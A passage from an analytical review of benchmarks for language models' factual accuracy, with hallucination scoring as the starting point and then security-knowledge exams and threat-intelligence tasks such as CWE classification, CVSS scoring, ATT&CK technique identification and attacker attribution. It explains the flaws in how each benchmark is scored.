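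net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

A wrong answer loses one point, the same penalty that Kalai and colleagues attach to a confidence threshold of 0.5. A model that always abstains scores zero, and in November 2025 only three of 36 models scored higher. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had one of the two highest accuracies, 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, so its net score works out to about −10.

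Scores have since risen steeply. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing the versions directly, because v1.1 has 3,000 questions, some of them new. But the company also removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the change of questions does not explain the improvement.

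The leading models reach their scores differently. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly. If the test deducted three points for each wrong answer instead of one, Claude's score would fall to about 2 and Gemini's to about 45.

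Artificial Analysis adjusts the domain scores to rank models within each domain, so the scores can't be used to tell whether law is harder than health. Security is not one of the six domains.

### Rates that cannot be compared

| Source | What it counts | What makes it an error |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | Answers about a court case | Conflict with the facts |
| *Who Checks the Citations?* | Case citations | The model invented the citation |
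| Magesh and colleagues | Whole answers | Any false statement, or a source that does not support the answer |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Whole responses | Fabricated or clinically inaccurate information |
| Fan and colleagues | Single claims (whole responses for programming) | A missing or unsupportive source (for programming, code that refers to something nonexistent) |
| Jackson and colleagues, hallucination rate | Questions not answered correctly | A wrong answer instead of an abstention or a partly correct answer |

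Because of these differences, the figures can't be compared directly. The 3.4% from Kenya and the 85.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 both concern medicine, but they don't contradict each other, because Fan and colleagues counted a true statement with the wrong source as an error and the Kenyan reviewers did not. The gap between 3.4% in Kenya and 17–33% in law also doesn't show that medicine is safer than law. The Kenyan clinicians supplied the patient's notes, whereas Magesh and colleagues wrote questions to probe known weaknesses and also counted sources that didn't support the answer as errors.

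Only the results on the shared set of 202 questions can measure the benefit of retrieval, because GPT-4's 58% in the first legal study and Lexis+ AI's 17% came from different questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience leaves out every question it got right, so it isn't the percentage of its answers that were wrong.

Among security tests, those that ask for a vulnerability's CWE type are closest in form to AA-Omniscience, because each question has one short answer. Even with these tests, only accuracy can be compared, and the questions may differ greatly in difficulty.

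### Change, records and costs

A single court decision can make decades of legal text out of date, as happened when the Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 2022. Lexis+ AI still applied *Casey*'s rule on abortion in a trial run before the main study. Renaming an ATT&CK tactic makes older text outdated in the same way. Medical guidelines change too, but Fan and colleagues used only guidelines from before 2023, so their results provide little evidence about recent revisions. Of the three fields, security probably gets new facts fastest, since NIST alone completed about 115 vulnerability entries a day in 2025. Tests built on settled facts will therefore tend to understate the errors that an analyst meets.

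Answers are easier to check when an authoritative record exists. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists, much as an analyst can check a CVE number. It is harder to establish whether the case supports a claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that this depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the status of the source, so a real citation is not enough. Medicine has guidelines, but no catalogue lists the right treatment for a particular patient, so these studies need clinicians as judges. In security, identifiers and published scores are the easiest facts to check against a record. Naming the attacker behind an intrusion is more like making a diagnosis, because it requires weighing incomplete evidence.

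When a court filing contains AI hallucinations, courts punish the lawyer who signed it with fines or a referral to the bar, and judges and opponents lose time checking it. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, a public tracker has recorded 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, more than half of them (1,264) from 2026. That count also reflects growing use and closer scrutiny, so it is not an error rate. People without a lawyer are more exposed. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that they may describe their case using a popular misconception, which the model then accepts and builds on. In medicine, the patient suffers the physical harm even when a clinician makes the final decision.

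In security, a wrong answer harms the organisation and the people whose data it holds. The error may also stay hidden for longer, because an attacker who benefits from an underrated vulnerability has a reason to keep quiet about it, whereas an opposing lawyer gains by exposing an invented case.

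## Multiple-choice exams of security knowledge

Most early tests of what language models know about security were multiple-choice exams. A program can mark these by comparing each letter with the answer key, whereas the medical studies needed physicians to read every response. SecQA and SecEval both date from 2023. SecQA has about 200 questions, all from one textbook. According to *RedSage* (2026), which introduces a language model for security work, SecEval has more than two thousand questions in nine areas, including cryptography, memory safety and web security. SecBench followed in 2024 with 47,910 questions in Chinese and English, but its makers released only 3,000. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports that 661 of these are multiple-choice questions in English. CTIBench and AthenaBench, two sets of tests on threat intelligence, also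 have multiple-choice parts.

### Writing ten thousand questions

CyberMetric is probably the best known of these exams. Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) built it from standards, books, research papers and other security publications, which they cut into pieces of 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). GPT-3.5 wrote ten four-option questions from each piece, for a total of 11,000. Falcon-180B, another language model, removed 1.7% of them for errors of grammar or meaning, and people spent 30 hours removing a further 2.3%.

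Until then, nobody had checked the answers. GPT-4, GPT-4o and a Mixtral model checked the remaining questions and flagged those whose answers looked wrong, and experts reviewed these. Some questions had more than one right answer. Others were out of date. For example, a 2015 source gave Apache as the most widely used web server, but the right answer in 2024 was Nginx. After more than 200 hours of expert work, 10,000 questions were left. There are also versions with 80, 500 and 2,000 questions, and experts checked every question in the two smallest.

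This procedure could favour the models that helped with it. If all three checking models agreed with a wrong answer, the question stayed in the exam, and those models could earn a point for repeating the mistake. GPT-4o, Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4-turbo took the first three places on the 2,000-question version, but they also led on the 500 questions that experts had checked in full, so the effect was probably small.

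### People and models in 2024

Tihanyi and colleagues gave all four versions to 25 models and the 80-question version to 30 volunteers, who were supposed to answer from memory.

| Who took the 80 questions | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% |
| Best person | 88.75% |
| 5 people with more than ten years' experience | 82.5–88.75% |
| 19 people with some experience, average | about 75% |
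| Llama 2 70B | 75% |
| 9 beginners, average | about 47% |

(The paper gives 72% as the average for experienced participants, but their individual scores average 75%.)

The other two volunteers had no security experience and scored 87.5% and 83.75%. Their wrong answers were mostly the same as GPT-3.5's, and both confirmed using it when the researchers asked. The researchers disqualified them, but their scores suggest that a novice with a 2024 chatbot could do as well on such an exam as people with a decade in the field.

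Tihanyi and colleagues conclude that machines had overtaken people at answering security questions from memory. That seems right for this exam, on which GPT-4o answered six more questions correctly than the best person. But the finding is narrow, because the volunteers came through the researchers' own contacts and had not prepared. The questions also range from cryptography to disaster recovery, which favours a model trained on text about all these subjects over a person who has specialised. And people at work can look up answers.

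One of the harder questions was how often to change a password, which only a few models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, answered correctly. For decades the usual advice was every 30 days or so. NIST now advises changing a password only when there is evidence that someone has stolen it, because people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them. This is a single question, but the error is similar to using the old name of a renamed ATT&CK tactic, since both answers are out of date.

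### Facts, concepts and procedures

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, based their exam, CSEBenchmark, on a syllabus so that it could show which facts a model lacks, which a single score cannot do. They merged three public roadmaps for people who want to enter the profession into a list of 345 "knowledge points". Practitioners sorted these into factual points, which an expert should have memorised; conceptual points, which require understanding (such as how the network protocol TCP works); and procedural points, which require practice (such as using a particular tool). GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions, and people spent 772 hours reviewing and correcting them. The finished exam has 11,050 questions.

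The marking is unusually strict. Each question comes in four versions, with the right answer as option A, B, C or D, and the model answers each version five times. It gets the point only if all 20 answers are right. This prevents a model from gaining points by always picking A when it doesn't know the answer, which would get about a quarter of those questions right in an ordinary exam.

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored highest of the 12 models, at 85.4%. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored lowest, at 53.0%.

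| Kind of knowledge | Knowledge points | Questions | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 121 | 660 | 94.9% | 80.0% |
| Conceptual | 136 | 2,386 | 94.8% | 78.5% |
| Procedural | 88 | 8,004 | 81.8% | 43.1% |

Every model did worst on procedural knowledge. On 29 knowledge points no model reached 80%, and 24 of these were procedural. Most of them concern specialised tools, such as Metasploit, which testers use to exploit vulnerabilities, and FTK Imager, which investigators use to copy disks. Yet some models did very well on procedural points about commands that any administrator uses, such as ping and grep. So the weakness seems to depend less on whether the knowledge is procedural than on how often a tool appears in the training text, which is also the explanation Wang and colleagues favour.

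The overall scores need careful interpretation. Procedural questions make up 72% of the exam but only a quarter of the syllabus, because the number of questions depended on the amount of source material. If the three kinds of question counted equally, GPT-4o would score 90.5%. Twelve knowledge points on web technology and programming, including SQL and Python, supply 43% of all questions, so the total largely measures programming knowledge. The program that extracted the models' answers also misread about 8% of a sample, and under the 20-answer rule a single misreading can lose a model the point. Wang and colleagues conclude that models fall short of experts, but they compare the models with a hypothetical expert who scores 100%. The best human participant in the CyberMetric study scored 88.75% under much more lenient conditions.

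They also tried to fill gaps in the models' knowledge by building a database of the questions and answers for each knowledge point on which a model had scored below 90%. The model then retried the items it had got wrong on three other security tests, this time with the five most relevant entries from the database. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 84% of its errors on one test of finding vulnerabilities in code, but the other gains were mostly much smaller. In matching CVE descriptions to CWE types, the four models corrected between 8% and 15% of their errors, and GPT-4o's errors fell from 248 in 1,000 to 226.

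Even these figures are probably too favourable. The models retried only the items they had got wrong, so the experiment could not detect cases where the extra material would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. It also did not compare the results with a second attempt made with no extra material or with irrelevant material. In finding vulnerabilities, a model would also correct many of its earlier errors if it simply reported flaws more readily. The experiment suggests that missing knowledge explains some failures, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many.

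### Questions from professional certificates

Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *CyberCertBench*, took their questions from certification exams, which security staff sit to prove their competence. They collected them from websites where candidates share exam questions, then removed duplicates and checked the answers by hand. The 437 questions fall into four groups:

- 200 on networking, from exams by the equipment maker Cisco
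- 141 on setting up and managing the products of Fortinet, a security company
- 43 on general concepts in the security of industrial control systems, which run power grids and factories
- 53 on ISA/IEC 62443, a series of formal standards for securing such systems

Keppler and colleagues gave the models five solved examples before each question. When several options were right, a model had to select all of them and no others. They tested 45 models, and also gave them the 80 questions from CyberMetric.

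| Exam | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric-80 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Cisco | 67.0% | 86.5% | 85.5% | 89.5% | 91.5% |
| Industrial concepts | 81.4% | 83.7% | 88.4% | 76.7% | 86.0% |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | 66.0% | 81.1% | 69.8% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| Fortinet products | 51.8% | 59.6% | 53.2% | 62.4% | 61.7% |

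The human standard in this study is a pass mark of about 80%, which Keppler and colleagues say is typical of such certificates. No people took the test. The leading models pass on Cisco networking, but every model fails on Fortinet's products. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, passes on the industrial standards. It got 43 answers right and its successor got 39, a difference too small to conclude that the successor knows less about them.

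After two and a half years of progress at OpenAI, GPT-5 got just two more questions right than GPT-3.5 on each of two exams, CyberMetric-80 and the Fortinet exam. GPT-3.5's score left almost no room for improvement on CyberMetric-80, but plenty on the Fortinet exam.

Keppler and colleagues suspect that the web contains little about formal standards and one company's products, so models had little to learn from. That agrees with other studies' findings on rare facts, but the question format may also matter. Many of the hardest Fortinet questions have several right options. If any combination of four options could be right, there are 15 possible answers instead of four, and a model that finds two of the three right options gets no credit. The question sources are also biased, since candidates tend to share the questions they found difficult or surprising.

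The researchers also made a harder version to separate the strongest models. It leaves out the half of the questions that at least two of three small models could answer. The score of Ministral 3B, one of those small models, fell from 62% to 18%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell relatively little.

### Scores in 2026

Berriche and colleagues published the most recent results in September 2026. They gave ten models eight sets of security tests, using the same rules for asking and marking throughout. Four of the sets are general multiple-choice exams that other researchers also use. One of these, MMLU, covers 57 academic and professional subjects and has 100 questions on computer security.

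| Exam | Questions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Lowest of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric-500 | 500 | 96.0% | 96.2% | 85.2% |
| MMLU, computer security | 100 | 87.0% | 90.0% | 74.0% |
| SecBench, English questions | 661 | 87.7% | 89.7% | 66.3% |
| SecEval | 2,189 | 82.0% | 71.8% | 57.0% |

Scores on CyberMetric are close to the maximum. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 19 of the 500 questions, and GPT-4o had already scored 93.4% on them in 2024. Scores on MMLU and SecBench are about 90%, which leaves a little room for improvement, though MMLU has so few questions that a score can be off by 7 points either way. SecEval and the Fortinet and ISA/IEC 62443 exams still distinguish between strong models. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.1, which has the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, so the best models can do at least as well as these figures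 show.

A low score on SecEval does not always mean a lack of knowledge. SecEval has 927 questions with more than one right option, but some are worded as if there were only one. Eight of the ten models answered between 10% and 33% of these with a single letter and got no credit for those answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.0% with SecEval's own program and 71.8% with the standardised one.

Such details can change scores enormously. CyberMetric's original prompt shows the model how to format an answer, with a placeholder where the letter should go. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, copied the placeholder instead of answering and scored 4.0%. With a clearer prompt, it scored 95.2%. SecEval's program limits the answer to five tokens. The service that Berriche and colleagues used for GPT-5.4 doesn't accept a limit that low, so every request failed and the model scored 0.3%. A similar problem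 may explain why a small model from Microsoft scored 5% on CyberMetric-80 in 2024, when random guessing would score about 25%.

Scores reported for the same benchmark may be based on different sets of questions. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) uses 595 questions from SecBench and 1,225 from SecEval, while Berriche and colleagues used 661 from SecBench and 2,189 from SecEval.

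### What a high score cannot show

One CSEBenchmark question asks how to make a system with local authentication more secure, and one of the four options is "Reduction of password strength". Anyone can rule that out without knowing what local authentication is. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions, and on the others it narrows the choice to m options and picks one at random. Its expected score is then

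score = k + (1 − k)/m

A model that knows 60% of the answers and can rule out two of four options on the rest will score 0.6 + 0.4/2, or 80%, by guessing between the other two. That is enough to reach the usual pass mark for a certificate. Without the options, it would answer 40% of the questions wrongly or not at all. Guessing adds less to high scores. On the same assumptions, a model that scores 96% knows about 92% of the answers.

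Wang and colleagues moved the right answer to different positions. This exposes a model that prefers a particular letter, but not one that rules out implausible options, because it can find the most plausible option in any position. During their review, they also found 216 questions whose wrong options were too simple or obvious, and had a model write better ones.

The exams also measure only accuracy, which rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue. A score of 90% therefore doesn't show whether a model would tell an analyst that it doesn't know an answer or make one up.

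The analyst also gives the model no options to choose from. An exam might ask for the weakness behind the BubbleUPnP flaw and offer CWE-611 along with three types unrelated to XML, so a model would only have to recognise the right one. To answer the analyst, it has to produce the right number out of 956. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5's trouble with reversed questions disappeared when the questions were multiple choice.

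In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues at IBM (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on several exams. It scored 87.4% on the 2,000-question CyberMetric but only 50.0% when it had to give the CWE type for a CVE description without answer options. After they trained a version of the model on security material, its score on the CWE task rose to 81.2%, while its CyberMetric score rose by only 0.4 points, so CyberMetric alone would have shown almost none of the improvement.

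The two tests also differ in subject, so the missing options can't explain the whole gap. Berriche and colleagues had four language models classify a sample of exam questions, and more than 95% of those from CyberMetric and SecBench required only recall of a fact, definition or standard step. None of CyberMetric's subject groups is about individual CVEs or threat actors, which an analyst is likely to ask about.

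Levi and colleagues also tested models on questions without answer options. Thirty security experts wrote 115 of these, on subjects such as the risk of a given command, and OpenAI's o3 judged which of two models gave the better answer. When o3 had reference documents, its judgments matched those of human experts in over 90% of cases. Such questions are closer to what an analyst sees, but the judging only ranks the answers, and the better one can still be wrong.

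## Classifying vulnerabilities, attack techniques and attackers

An analyst's question usually comes without answer options, as do four of the five tasks in *CTIBench* (Alam and colleagues, 2024). *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) updated the tasks with newer material and added a sixth, in which the model chooses countermeasures. ATT&CK calls countermeasures "mitigations" and gives each one a number, such as M1047 for auditing. In both sets of tests, the model has only the prompt and its memory.

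| Task | What the model gets | What it must return | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A question with four options (CTIBench) or five (AthenaBench) | One letter | Accuracy |
| Weakness type | A CVE description | One CWE number | Accuracy |
| Severity | A CVE description | A CVSS version 3.1 vector | Average error in points (CTIBench), or that error as a percentage (AthenaBench) |
| Technique | A description of malware (CTIBench) or a short attack scenario (AthenaBench) | All matching ATT&CK techniques (CTIBench) or the best one (AthenaBench) | F1 (CTIBench) or accuracy (AthenaBench) |
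| Attribution | A threat report without the attacker's name | The threat actor | Accuracy |
| Countermeasures (AthenaBench only) | A short attack scenario | ATT&CK mitigation numbers | F1 |

CTIBench's original scores are for five models that were available in mid-2024:

| CTIBench task | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 71.0% | 54.1% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 61.3% |
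| Weakness type | 72.0% | 67.2% | 66.6% | 65.9% | 44.7% |
| Severity, average error | 1.31 | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.83 | 1.91 |
| Techniques, F1 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Attribution | 52% | 44% | 38% | 52% | 28% |

For AthenaBench, Alam and colleagues tested twelve models in 2025, including these five:

| AthenaBench task | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
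| Knowledge | 78.7% | 85.2% | 92.0% | 89.1% | 71.8% |
| Weakness type | 63.1% | 71.3% | 71.6% | 71.2% | 42.8% |
| Severity | 84.7% | 84.7% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 74.0% |
| Technique | 35.8% | 51.6% | 76.0% | 76.2% | 16.4% |
| Attribution | 31.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 31.0% | 24.0% |
| Countermeasures, F1 × 100 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 32.6 | 28.4 | 3.6 |

GPT-5 answered 92.0% of the knowledge questions correctly but named the right attacker in only 39% of cases, and its F1 for countermeasures was 32.6 out of 100. AthenaBench's overall score for GPT-5, 66.1%, is hard to interpret because it is a plain average of six scores on very different scales. Blind guessing would get 20% of the five-option questions right and almost none of the CWE numbers, but it can earn about half marks for severity.

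Berriche and colleagues ran AthenaBench on ten models in April and May 2026. With the original scoring, the best model averaged 76.8% on the five tasks other than countermeasures. GPT-5's 2025 scores on those tasks average 72.8%, so the gain was small if the 2026 average weights the tasks equally. Stronger models have come out since.

### Knowledge questions and shared mistakes

GPT-4o wrote most of CTIBench's knowledge questions from ATT&CK and CWE pages, and people checked them against the sources. Models generally did better on CWE than on ATT&CK, which Alam and colleagues attribute to ATT&CK changing more often. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, got only 75.65% of the CWE questions right.

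Telling the models to reason before they answered made little difference overall. GPT-4 Turbo wrote about six times as much text and gained less than one percentage point. GPT-3.5 gained five points and Llama 3 8B lost more than five. Alam and colleagues suspect that the questions mostly test memory. All five models predate those trained specifically to reason, so the result may not hold for GPT-5 and its successors.

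The larger models also tended to miss the same questions. On a scale where 0 means that two models' errors were unrelated and 1 means that they missed exactly the same questions, the correlation was 0.52 between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5, 0.54 between Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B, and 0.55 between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. All five models missed the same 293 of the 2,500 questions, compared with about 15 expected if their errors had been independent.

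An analyst who checks one model's answer with a second model therefore catches fewer errors than the accuracy figures suggest. Llama 3 70B got 34% of all the questions wrong, but at a correlation of 0.55, it would also miss about 75% of the questions that GPT-4 Turbo missed.

Many of the 293 questions concern countermeasures or attackers' tools. One is about how the ransomware Clop avoids detection in a sandbox, an isolated machine for studying malware (it uses the sleep command). Few documents discuss such details, which could explain why every model missed them. A mistake in the answer key would have the same effect, because correct answers would be marked wrong.

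Alam and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 may have a modest advantage on AthenaBench's knowledge questions because it wrote them. In their example question, the model must choose what a defender should do first about KONNI, malware that changes a Windows component called ComSysApp so that it loads a malicious DLL (a file of program code), and then registers itself as a service. The right option is to disable and audit ComSysApp and its service registrations and to block the malicious DLL. None of the other four options mentions ComSysApp or the DLL, so a reader who has never heard of KONNI could find the answer by matching words. If many questions are like this one, GPT-5's score of 92.0% overstates how well it could answer an analyst's questions without being given options.

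### From a description to a weakness type

AthenaBench's example for this task is a vulnerability in a WordPress plugin for online shops. According to the CVE description, the plugin is vulnerable to Cross-Site Request Forgery, in which an attacker tricks an administrator into clicking a link that sends an unintended command to the site. As with BubbleUPnP, the description includes the weakness's name, so the model only has to supply the number, CWE-352. Only an exact match counts, so the parent of the right type scores no better than an unrelated type.

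The best scores on this task have barely changed. GPT-4 Turbo scored 72.0% on CTIBench in 2024, and GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 71% and 72% on AthenaBench in 2025. Gemma 4, from 2026, scored 70.9% on CTIBench in the audit by Berriche and colleagues. The two tests use different vulnerabilities, but it is still surprising that models of such different ages score so similarly.

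The small model that Levi and colleagues trained on security material reached 81.2% on this kind of task, which suggests that the descriptions contain enough information for a score well above 72%. One possible explanation for the gap is that several types are often defensible, and the people who label CVEs have habitual ways of choosing among them. A model could learn those habits from thousands of labelled examples but is unlikely to learn them from general text.

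In CTIBench, accuracy rose with description length for every model except Llama 3 8B, peaked at 54 to 69 words, and fell for the longest descriptions. Alam and colleagues think it fell because a long description contains more phrases that could match some weakness. The BubbleUPnP description has more than 70 words, but over two-thirds of them describe what attackers can do after exploiting the flaw, and MITRE's analyst ignored that part. More complicated flaws may also have longer descriptions, in which case shortening them would not help.

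Gemma 4's score depends heavily on how the test is run. It scored 70.9% in a new run for which Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts and the marking. With CTIBench's original set-up, it gave a readable CWE number for only two of the 1,000 descriptions, and both were right. The scoring program ignored the other 998 and reported an accuracy of 100%. If unreadable answers count as wrong, the accuracy with the original set-up is 0.2%.

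Llama 3.3 70B failed in another way on one of the descriptions. It began with the right type, CWE-79 (cross-site scripting), then went through CWE-184 and CWE-707, rejecting each, and never settled on an answer. It got no credit, although an analyst who read only the opening lines would have classified the vulnerability correctly.

### Calculating a CVSS score

For severity, the model returns a vector, and software calculates the score from it, so a slip in arithmetic does not count against the model. The calculation follows version 3.1 of the CVSS standard, published by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams. Each value of the first seven properties has a weight:

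| Property | Weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The eighth property, scope (S), determines which version of the formula applies. Scope is "unchanged" if the effects stay within one security boundary. In that case:

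impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

score = impact + exploitability, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

A flaw with no impact scores 0, however easy it is to exploit.

The vector for the BubbleUPnP flaw has the attack properties AV:N, AC:L, PR:N and UI:N, an unchanged scope (S:U), and high ratings for all three kinds of harm (C:H, I:H and A:H). The impact score is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. The exploitability score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

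If a model overlooks the word "unauthenticated" and decides that the attacker needs an ordinary account, PR changes from N to L. Its weight falls from 0.85 to 0.62, and the exploitability falls to 2.84. The sum is then 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8, so the rating drops from "critical" to "high".

If the scope is changed, the standard uses a different impact formula. With b for the part in square brackets above, it is:

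impact = 7.52 × (b − 0.029) − 3.25 × (b − 0.02)¹⁵

A changed scope raises the weights for low and high privileges to 0.68 and 0.50, and multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08 before the cap. The BubbleUPnP vector would then score 10.

### What an accuracy of 85% means for severity

Both tests compare the calculated score with the official one and average the size of the differences. This average is the mean absolute deviation, or MAD. CTIBench uses it directly, while AthenaBench converts it into a percentage:

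accuracy = 1 − MAD / 7.7

The 7.7 is the difference between the highest official score in the data, 10, and the lowest, 2.3. A model that is wrong by one point on average therefore still gets 87%. GPT-5's 85.4% corresponds to an average error of 1.12 points, slightly more than Gemini 1.5's 1.09 points on CTIBench's vulnerabilities in 2024.

The scale also makes poor answers look good. A program that ignored the description and always answered 6.1 would never be more than 3.9 points off, so its accuracy would be at least 49%. An average error of more than a point is enough to move many vulnerabilities into a different severity band, so it is too large to support Alam and colleagues' conclusion that models can "reliably map descriptions to severity vectors".

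The measure doesn't check the vector itself, either. "Low privileges required" and "user interaction required" have the same weight, 0.62. If the attacker needs an account but the model answers that the victim must click on something, the score is 8.8 either way and the model gets full marks. A defender would restrict accounts in the first case and warn users in the second.

MAD also doesn't show the direction of the errors. In CTIBench, all five models overestimated severity more often than they underestimated it, and the two Llama models did so most. This is a problem for a team that can fix only some of its vulnerabilities, because a model that rates nearly everything as critical doesn't help the team identify the worst ones. CTIBench's prompt may have contributed to the bias, because its example of the right format is a vector that scores 9.8. Repeating the test with a milder example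 would show how much the example matters.

The models were fairly accurate on attack vector, attack complexity and user interaction. They did worse on privileges, scope, confidentiality and integrity, probably because CVE descriptions often leave out the necessary details, as Alam and colleagues suggest. Errors in these properties can change the score considerably. A flaw that lets anyone on the network crash a program, but not read or change data, scores 7.5. If the model also rates the impact on confidentiality and integrity as high, the score rises to 9.8. As with weakness types, longer descriptions helped up to a point, but errors rose sharply for the longest ones.

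Unreadable answers are a problem here too, because AthenaBench's scoring program leaves out any vector it can't read. This affected nine of the ten models that Berriche and colleagues tested. Gemma 4 scored 85.4% this way, the same as GPT-5 in 2025. When the researchers counted each unreadable answer as an error of 10 points, Gemma 4's score fell to zero. That penalty is harsh, because a readable vector would rarely be that far off, but leaving out the failures is clearly too generous.

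### Identifying techniques

In CTIBench, the model reads a description of a piece of malware, such as Janicab, and lists every ATT&CK technique in it. The prompt includes all the technique numbers for company networks, but the model still has to recall which behaviour each one covers. GPT-4 Turbo did best by a wide margin, with an F1 of 0.64. CTIBench calls the measure micro-F1 in the text and macro-F1 in the results table, so it is unclear how much rare techniques count towards the score.

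AthenaBench has no such list, but each question has only one technique as its answer. GPT-5 rewrote ATT&CK's technique descriptions as short scenarios, so that a model could not answer just by recognising MITRE's wording. In one scenario, an attacker with administrator access stops a Windows server's protection software, keeps it from scanning after a restart, sets it to ignore a folder and turns off event logging. The correct answer is T1562, Impair Defenses.

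Scores on this task improved the most between generations of models, from 35.8% for GPT-4 to 76.0% for GPT-5. Reasoning may be part of the cause, since Calderon and colleagues found that it helps models recall stored facts. Size probably matters too. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model that can also reason, scored only 51.6%. Qwen3 4B, the smallest model in the study, scored 5.6%.

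The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Berriche and colleagues tested their ten models on the same scenarios with no solved examples, with a few, and with an instruction to reason step by step. Scores differed by up to 40 percentage points. One reason is that AthenaBench's program scores only the last line of the response, so a model gets no credit for a technique that it identifies in its reasoning but doesn't repeat at the end.

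### Naming the attacker

CTIBench tests attribution with 50 security company reports in which placeholders replace the names of the group and its campaigns. An answer is correct if it gives the group's name or an alias. For instance, GPT-4 Turbo's answer of OilRig counted as correct for a report on CHRYSENE, an Iranian espionage group, because both names refer to the same group.

Alam and colleagues also report a more lenient score that counts "plausible" answers. Their program starts from the model's answer and follows links between names. An answer is correct if the program reaches the right group through aliases alone, and plausible if it must also follow a link between related groups. Counting plausible answers raises GPT-4 Turbo's score from 52% to 86%.

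One plausible answer was APT35, when the right one was MuddyWater. Both groups are Iranian and attack targets in the Middle East, so an analyst would get the right country but the wrong group. The paper describes a plausible answer as one given when the report has too little detail to identify the attacker, but the program doesn't check for that. It also doesn't limit the number of links, so it can accept a group that is only distantly related to the right one.

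Some answers were simply wrong. GPT-4 Turbo attributed a report on APT41, a Chinese group, to APT29, the Russian group behind the Zimbra attacks. Its explanation was that APT29 had been active since 2012 and spied for a state, which is true of many groups.

For AthenaBench, GPT-5 reduced each report to a list of facts in which "they" stands for the attacker. People then removed identifying clues it had missed, such as "the Russian GRU hacking group". But the lists can still name the attacker's malware. The published example, whose answer is APT41, mentions VOLDEMORT, DUSTTRAP and TOUGHPROGRESS, and someone who remembers who uses those three programs needs little else from the list to answer correctly.

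Alam and colleagues attribute the low scores to a weakness in abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence. The example suggests that missing facts are at least part of the problem, as does the rise in GPT-5's accuracy from 39% to 63% when it could search the web.

Two models of 2026 did much better on CTIBench than on AthenaBench, according to Berriche and colleagues:

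| Attribution test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CTIBench, without credit for plausible answers | 74.0% | 86.0% |
| AthenaBench | 33.0% | 47.0% |

The CTIBench reports have been online, with the attackers' names, since 2024 or earlier, so these models may have been trained on them. The tests also differ in how they score aliases. GPT-5.4 scored 33% on AthenaBench and GPT-5 scored 39%, but the benchmark has only 100 attribution questions, so chance could easily produce a six-point difference.

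The two tests also rank the models differently. The correlation between their rankings of the ten models was 0.24 for attribution and 0.29 for severity. At those levels, the tests put the same model ahead in only about 62% of pairs for attribution and 65% for severity, compared with 50% by chance. A buyer choosing a model for attribution could easily pick a different one depending on which test they used.

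### Choosing countermeasures

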